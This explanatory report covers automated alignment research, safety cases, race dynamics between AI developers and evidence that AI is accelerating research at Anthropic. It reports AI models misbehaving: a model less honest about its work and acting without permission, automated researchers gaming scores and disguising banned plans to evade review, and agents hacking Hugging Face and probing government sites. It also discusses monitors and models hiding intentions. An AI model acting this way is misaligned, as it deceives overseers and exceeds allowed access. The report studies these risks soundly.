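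The starting AI wouldn't have to be perfect. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a wider version of the basin in Christiano's argument, in which each generation makes the next wiser as well as more correctable. Wisdom matters because a perfectly obedient AI with poor judgment could still make its successors more capable faster than it learned to align them. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but doesn't know how hard it is to get into. It also mostly assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately, which leaves out a large part of the problem.

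More recently, OpenAI has started to formalize the decision to move from one stage of a model's development to the next. It borrows the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company, which is roughly the kind of AI that a handover needs. It argues that the stakes in this setting are low if the computers around the system are secure enough. That claim is doubtful if the system's research shapes its successor, because the system's mistakes could then outlast it.

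OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, before anyone uses the model. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should clean up practice tasks that reward cheating and limit how often a model may recognize that it is in a test. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model might then learn to hide its intentions from monitors. Developers should also keep records that no agent can alter and have a monitor that can pause a training run automatically. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

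By August 2026, OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By November, it required one safety review before a model could move from training to use by employees and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's strongest models also attack its training environment to look for ways out, one of the auditing jobs in the handover procedure.

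OpenAI has withheld at least one model for being poorly aligned. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A newer model can therefore be less aligned than the one before it, and testing can at least sometimes reveal this. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. That is reasonable if the problem came from the later stages of training, but if some of it is in the base, future models will start with it too.

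### How well AIs do alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AIs can find good alignment methods, as A must in step 2. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure:

- agreeing with users' false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick
- following instructions hidden in data
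- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and shared the result with the others. The methods couldn't use answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

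On each test, they measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. They then combined the results from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. For example, a method that closes 64% of the gap on one test and 36% on another scores √(0.64 × 0.36) = 48%, while one that closes all of the gap on one test and none on the other scores zero. The ordinary average is 50% in both cases.

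The AIs made progress on all ten failures. Their methods also helped on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations with Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke bad behavior, the retrained models did better on almost every failure. But when the AIs tried to improve results on only one test, the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures, the best AI method beat the best human one, and the AIs took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AIs' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would typically be more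 than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence that people could choose the tests, let AIs search for promising methods, and then refine what the AIs find.

They also tried something closer to a handover. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, making more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best method used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but it is an easy case because the two models were only 2 points apart on Epoch AI's index and the early version had already had some alignment training. The score also came from the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to make the model do better on, and it covered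 only the ten known failures.

A monitor confirmed that the automated researchers cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an AI resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an AI imitated the format of a test in the training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past review. None of the 39 was the winning method for any failure. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their AIs weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

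Research without an automatic score went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each paper, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

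The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budgets for model use. They drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets. Other AIs reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never accepted one, and raised many of the problems the human authors later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and neither tested alignment research in particular. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the problems are less likely to have come from one model or its software. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

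The two sets of results fit Carlsmith's distinction between work that people can check and work they can't. A handover depends on both kinds. An AI can search for a method that makes a model less deceptive on a given test, but somebody also has to judge whether the test resembles what the model will face later.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that bad judgment on such questions could be disastrous even if no AI is scheming. AIs could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment that leads people to deploy a misaligned system by accident. For example, A might correctly report that B passed 1,000 tests but wrongly treat the results as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence when the tests all came from the same few templates. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* raises the concern that early successes would make people complacent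 just as the errors became more serious.

Capability research has better feedback than alignment research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, pointed out that people can tell whether AI is becoming more capable from revenue, and later from the output of chips and electricity, but have to judge alignment themselves and may be mistaken. AIs may therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research, however hard people try to automate both.

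### The argument for putting the handover first

People could work directly on aligning AIs far more capable than today's. The argument for preparing the first handover instead has six premises:

1. AIs will do a growing share of the work of designing, training and testing their successors.
2. Eventually people will be able to check only a small part of that work.
3. From then on, whether new systems are aligned will depend mainly on whether the older ones try to align them and know how.
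4. If an early handover goes wrong, people may be unable to repair the lineage later.
5. If it goes well, trusted AIs can help solve the alignment problems that people haven't solved.
6. Work done beforehand can make the handover more likely to go well, and companies won't do enough of it by default.

If all six hold, preparing the handover should come before alignment problems that trusted AIs could take on later.

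Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and how few transcripts reach a person already support the first two premises well. If people keep a fixed reference and plant faults to test the auditors, they can still influence systems whose work they mostly don't read, so the third premise would be too strong. The fourth depends on what each generation of AI passes on. If the AIs inherit the wrong values but still accept correction, people can fix those values.

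The fifth premise is much better supported for measurable failures than for open questions. The sixth is only partly true. Redwood Research expects ordinary commercial incentives to solve part of the problem, because customers also want AIs that do well on work that is hard to check. Extra effort should therefore go to things customers don't pay for, such as finding faults that don't bother users or measuring how often an AI auditor misses a problem.

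None of this is a reason to hand over quickly. Redwood Research would much prefer more time for safety work. But it worries that companies will keep building more capable AIs while putting off preparations for a handover because the idea sounds frightening.

### Objections to giving it priority

One objection is that this just restates the alignment problem. If an AI had a reliable method for making an aligned successor, people could use the same method to make the first aligned AI. If nobody has such a method, people would be betting everything on an AI finding one, using an untried approach to a problem of unknown difficulty.

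The objection holds for the first trusted system, which people have to align without help from an earlier one. But the first system can be much weaker than the last, which makes it easier to test. It might also be able to align a slightly more capable successor, even if nobody, including the system itself, could directly align a superintelligence. Relying on successors also adds the requirement that alignment survive many handovers.

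Even if later AIs will be better at alignment than people or today's models, people can leave to them only the problems that come after a successful first handover. Waiting doesn't help people decide whether to trust the first AI that takes over the work, because that AI could argue convincingly that it was trustworthy whether or not it was. The results from Chen and colleagues partly support leaving the work to AIs. Starting the AIs from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so people's time may be better spent building tests than inventing methods for known failures.

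Others object that a way to pass on values is useless until people know which values are right. This is a strong objection to passing on an AI's own values, or a specification that nobody may change. It is weaker if the lineage passes on a readiness to accept correction, because people can then change their minds. But they would still have to decide who may correct the lineage, since one that reliably obeyed a dictator would be a disaster for everyone else even though it had solved the handover problem.

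Faithful copying also preserves faults, such as the inherited instruction to skip a security check. Pu and colleagues cite another survey that found only limited evidence of faults being repaired across successor systems. Chen and colleagues point out that consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when someone rewords a question, can similarly strengthen misaligned tendencies the model already has.

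Given this objection, the scheme should be designed so that a handover preserves the reference and the means of correction but leaves B as free as possible to differ from A where A was wrong. Developers could train B from scratch, have an unrelated model audit it, and keep older versions so that they can return to one that predates a fault. They should also look hardest for faults in A before the first handover, when only one model needs fixing.

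### One scheme for several lineages

A successful handover at one company protects only that company's lineage. If its rivals skip the work, some of the other AGIs may still be misaligned, and the careful company may fall behind. To protect people in a world with several competing AGIs, a scheme therefore has to be one that rival developers know about and can use without spending too much time or money.

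Suppose there are five lineages. Each has a 95% chance of staying aligned if its developer uses a good scheme, and a 50% chance if not. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Who uses the scheme | Chance that at least one lineage stays aligned | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 99.7% | 6% |
| All five, with independent failures | Over 99.99% | 77% |
| All five, with failures fully shared | 95% | 95% |

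Sharing the scheme is very valuable if a single misaligned AGI can ruin everything. If one aligned AGI can protect everybody, sharing makes little difference and could be harmful if all the lineages then fail together. Developers could keep much of the benefit and reduce the shared risk by exchanging methods but using different tests and auditors. They should also keep some test cases secret so that no model trains on them.

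Redwood Research measures how much work a scheme adds after a handover by comparing the research needed to keep AIs good enough to defer to with the research needed to make them more capable. If making the next generation more capable takes two months and the alignment work takes 20% as much effort, the developer needs about 12 more days. If the alignment work takes ten times as much effort, the developer needs another 20 months. Redwood Research guesses that, after a good start, AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, though a developer in a close race may not have a lead that long.

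Known failures may be cheap to fix. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and the code and tests are public. But some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. Experiments on those failures would take much longer, and alignment could fall behind capabilities even while it was improving.

Redwood Research suggests that trusted AIs could publish alignment methods and persuade other developers to use them. A rival has a reason to adopt a method that makes its product more reliable, but less reason to adopt one that only slows it down. Shared rules would help get the second kind adopted. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. OpenAI has also called for international standards that define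 good evidence of safety, and says the discussions should cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. It would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, because those figures come from the company's internal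 code.

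## How a race between developers uses up the time for checking

Checking a new model before using it to help build the next one takes time, which reduces a developer's lead in a race. How much of that lead the developer will give up depends on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this choice as a game. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding to s hurts a team's chances as much as losing the same amount of c. When the winner turns on its AI, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster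 for everyone, including itself.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chooses s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − 0.4, which would then be the follower's chance of a good outcome. If the follower stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

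(1 − e)s ≥ s − 0.4, which means s ≤ 0.4/e.

The leader therefore chooses 0.4/e, or 1 if that is smaller. With full enmity (e = 1), it chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.8 and the chance is 20%. If e is 0.4 or less, it can choose 1 and take no risk. The leader wins in all of these cases, so the threat of being overtaken is enough to make it less safe.

The result also depends on what the teams know. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. A larger μ means that skill decides more of the race and risk-taking less. The table gives the chance of disaster at the Nash equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing only its own choice:

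| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses (at most 1) | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | μ/(2e) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | c/(1 + e) | 67% | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | Lead/e, for the leader | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Enmity between developers raises the risk, and the risk is also higher when skill matters less to who wins. More surprisingly, *Racing to the Precipice* points out that knowing more about rivals tends to raise it too. A leader that knows the race is close cuts its safety level sharply. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but it can't be more than completely safe, so these gains don't make up for the safety lost in close races.

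This rule has exceptions. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's.

More teams increase the risk because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if no team knows any team's capabilities, and from 42% to 67% if every team knows all of them.

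The model has a single race with a single winner, and safety precautions only slow a team down. Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), instead modeled a race over many rounds, in which developers who skip precautions move faster but may suffer setbacks or get caught. If a developer can reach a dominant position soon, those who ignore safety tend to win. But rules improve the outcome only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race, society may even be better off if developers take more risks. The harm a race does therefore depends on how long it is likely to last.

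### How many checks a lead can pay for

Suppose a developer leads its rival by L weeks and spends v more weeks than the rival on checking each generation. The rival catches up after L/v generations. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is seven weeks. With a lead of that length and two extra weeks of checking per generation, L/v is 3.5, so the developer is a week ahead after three generations and a week behind after four.

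A check shortens a developer's lead only by the time it takes beyond what the rival spends on its own checks. If the rival spends ten days, a two-week check shortens the lead by four days, and the same seven weeks of lead allow 12 checks instead of three. If both spend the same time, the lead doesn't change. This is why Anthropic said it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, and why a rule that makes everybody check can be worth more than a large lead.

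A fixed delay uses up more of a developer's lead when its rival progresses faster. Suppose a developer leads by 4 points on a capability index, and its rival gains 16 points a year. The rival needs 13 weeks to reach the developer's current level, which is enough time for six two-week checks. If the rival's pace doubles, it needs only six and a half weeks, enough for three checks. The rival then gains 1.2 points during each check instead of 0.6.

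The time a developer has for checking depends on its rival's pace. If the developer's own AI doubles the developer's pace while the rival still gains 16 points a year, the developer can stop work half the time to run checks and still keep its lead. Automated research therefore gives a leader more time for checking if the leader keeps the methods to itself, and less if everyone else gets them too.

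But even a developer with a secure lead may have less time to check each generation. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model does more of the work of building the next, the next one arrives sooner, leaving less time to verify it. Suppose the first successor takes 26 weeks to build, and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The tenth then takes three and a half weeks. A three-week check would add 12% to the time needed for the first successor and 86% for the tenth.

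AIs could also speed up checking, since thousands of copies can run tests at once, but that doesn't help with faults that appear only after weeks of work. The checks that are easiest to speed up are often the ones that rely most on AI judgment.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the pace has already changed comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with staff.

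Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings METR published on November 5. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

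The estimate changes a lot with the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and the result when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains why METR's figure is higher than one Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
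|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Range across methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace increased by 0.9 times its old level, 80% of that increase is about 0.7, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was.

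Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. Those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as working without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

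According to METR, AI still speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. METR also saw no major bottleneck, such as a lack of data or computing power for experiments, that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

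Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, and it said where they depended on redacted material. But even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the redacted evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

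Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could help others go faster. If he is right that others would speed up, publishing the details would shorten everyone's time for checking. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a rival.

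### A threshold that may already be behind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing risk as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains the definition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

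In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In early November, it wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has.

METR also reviewed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration.

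A change in pace becomes clear only after months of data, and the models keep improving in the meantime. METR's study took 11 weeks. At double the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 22 weeks. A company that wants its safeguards ready at such a threshold would have to start on them well before it can show that the threshold is near.

McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering the speed of its progress, where it stands relative to its policy, and new safety and security measures. The analysis could show whether the company agrees with Cotra. It would be less useful as a check on METR, since Anthropic and METR would be working from much of the same internal data.

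### Another explanation for the jump

The most serious doubt about METR's conclusion concerns the cause of the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credits that jump to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models didn't make a similar jump until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

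This would fit METR's finding that the speed-up is smaller when other companies' models are included, because those companies' faster progress before October 2025 would already be part of the comparison. It would also fit METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025.

According to Rodriguez, METR responds to explanations of this kind by saying that a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is less convincing as a reply to nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR may have better evidence in the redacted part of its report, but readers can't assess it.

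If a new training method caused the jump, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, steady pace. If AI research assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other companies with similar assistants should speed up again. A few more models from each company would help to distinguish the two explanations, but waiting for them would use up some of the time that an early warning is supposed to provide.

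The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This fit still shows an acceleration, though a somewhat smaller one than METR's, and it leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models.

METR says it may have overestimated the speedup, because its index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate may instead be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further. Because the index covers easily checked tasks, the doubled pace may not extend to alignment research, much of which is hard to score.

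### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the forecasters now think a company will probably have a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Roughly, this means the company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

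They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
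| Keep only runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from one company. The February date deserves particular caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' full model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. The remaining runs were therefore very unlikely under the model, and they may fit one surprising number without being right about what comes next. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

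If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the last method loses its basis. The first is less affected, because it extends the recent pace whether or not AI caused it. Lifland and colleagues note that the faster trend alone would bring their forecast forward, even if automation adds nothing further.

Cotra's post includes a more dramatic extrapolation, which she calls naive, in which the acceleration compounds and produces superintelligence within a year. It assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, which hasn't been shown. METR did not see a bottleneck that would prevent this, but not seeing one in 11 weeks, while the information kept changing, is a fairly weak reason to expect none.

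The forecasts surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Zvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because of the urgency and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the main conclusions.

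In budgeting time for checking, the pace of AI development matters more than the exact month an AI arrives. A developer that plans to spend two years working out how to check its next AIs needs to know whether it has two years. It loses some money and perhaps some of its lead if it finishes early, but if it finishes late, the AIs that people needed to check may already be building the next ones.

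### What "too late" would mean

Developers can run out of time because successors become too capable to check. People and older AIs could still run tests, but they could no longer tell a good result from one that only looks good. More time would then help only if it led to a better way of checking.

This could happen even while developers spend as much time on checks as they can spare. Suppose a thorough check takes 4 weeks today and each new generation takes 20% longer to check than the last. Suppose a developer can spare 12 weeks today, and this falls by 20% per generation as the race speeds up. The second successor needs 5.8 weeks of checking and gets 7.7, but the third needs 6.9 and gets only 6.1. The developer started with three times as much time as it needed and had too little three generations later, although neither number changed much at any step.

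Time for checking can also run out because systems spread too widely to recall. A company can retrain or shut down a model that runs only on its own computers. Once the model's weights are published or stolen, copies can run anywhere, and nobody can be sure of finding them all. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its new model may have only about that long before a model with a similar ability is free to download.

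Theft could further shorten the time for checking. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The recipe alone would be enough to spread the ability, even if the original model never left its datacenter. The thief would also become a close rival, reducing the original developer's lead and leaving it time for fewer checks.

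The situation is probably beyond repair only when a model has both spread widely and become too capable to check. A model that has spread widely but is still weak may be manageable, because defenders have stronger ones. If a model is too capable to check but runs only on one company's computers, the people in charge could in principle still turn it off, provided they suspected it and it had not yet found a way to stop them. Security and limits on release help contain a model, while slower training and better tests help preserve oversight, so a developer that works on only one of the two problems could still run out of time to deal with the other.

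### Whether rivalry defeats restraint

The events of 2026 only partly fit the idea that competition always overcomes caution. If it always did, no developer would stop on its own, and no agreement between developers would slow anyone down.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest evidence that a race uses up the time for checking. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level also depends on the size of its lead. A company that follows such a rule will be least willing to pause when the race is closest.

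OpenAI's behavior is evidence against the claim that a race uses up the time for checking. In July 2026, a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In September it stopped training its latest models after further incidents and said it would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. No rival had agreed to stop at the same time.

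The first pause lasted two weeks, less than a third of a seven-week lead, so it left most of the lead intact. All of these pauses also followed incidents that could hurt OpenAI itself, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. In the race model, the only possible accident ends the game for everybody. Real developers can have smaller accidents first and become more careful, but this works only for faults that appear while people can still fix them. A fault that stays hidden until a successor is much more capable would cause no earlier accident for developers to learn from.

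Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow research. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. The Indian Express reports that the recent progress METR measured at Anthropic involved three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. For a lineage of AIs, the important date is when a model begins to help build its successor. That can be months before customers see the model, so rules that apply only at public release would not cover that work.

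On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. METR found that in October Anthropic was still improving its models at about double the earlier pace. Amodei wanted the companies to slow down together, so Anthropic had not quite broken a promise. But within a month or so, public support from most of the leading developers had not been enough to slow even Anthropic.

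Anthropic did commit to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish says METR's study began before this commitment and is separate from it, but he considers the study a good example of why such evaluators are useful. A company in a race gives up much less of its lead by letting evaluators in than by pausing, which may be why it could agree to evaluators on its own. But evaluators can only report that progress is too fast. Someone else has to be willing to slow it down, and the company may also control what the evaluators can publish.

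Investors may make it harder to pause. KSL reports that Anthropic plans to go public in November, in what could be the largest stock offering ever. Shareholders who buy at a price based on rapid growth may not welcome a pause, though they would also lose a great deal in a serious accident.

Governments have so far done little to change the incentives. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. It might still help if auditors make it harder for a company to skip checks its rivals perform, because a careful company would then fall less far behind. But a company that expected its rivals to ignore the accord would have little reason to give up its lead by following it.

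The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could reduce the chance that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. It doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI, so an American company that paused would still have to worry about Chinese companies.

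Lifland and colleagues go much further and call for a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement of the kind proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the race model, such an agreement could work by holding every team to the same high level of safety, so that none gains by cutting it. It could also reduce enmity if the countries agreed to share the benefits, because each would have less to fear from coming second.

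Each side of an agreement would have to be able to detect cheating, and the reward for cheating grows with the pace of research. If AI has doubled that pace, a month of secret training achieves what two months used to. Inspectors would then have half as long to find a hidden project before it made a given amount of progress, and less if the pace rose again. An agreement signed later would therefore need faster and more intrusive inspections to give the same protection.
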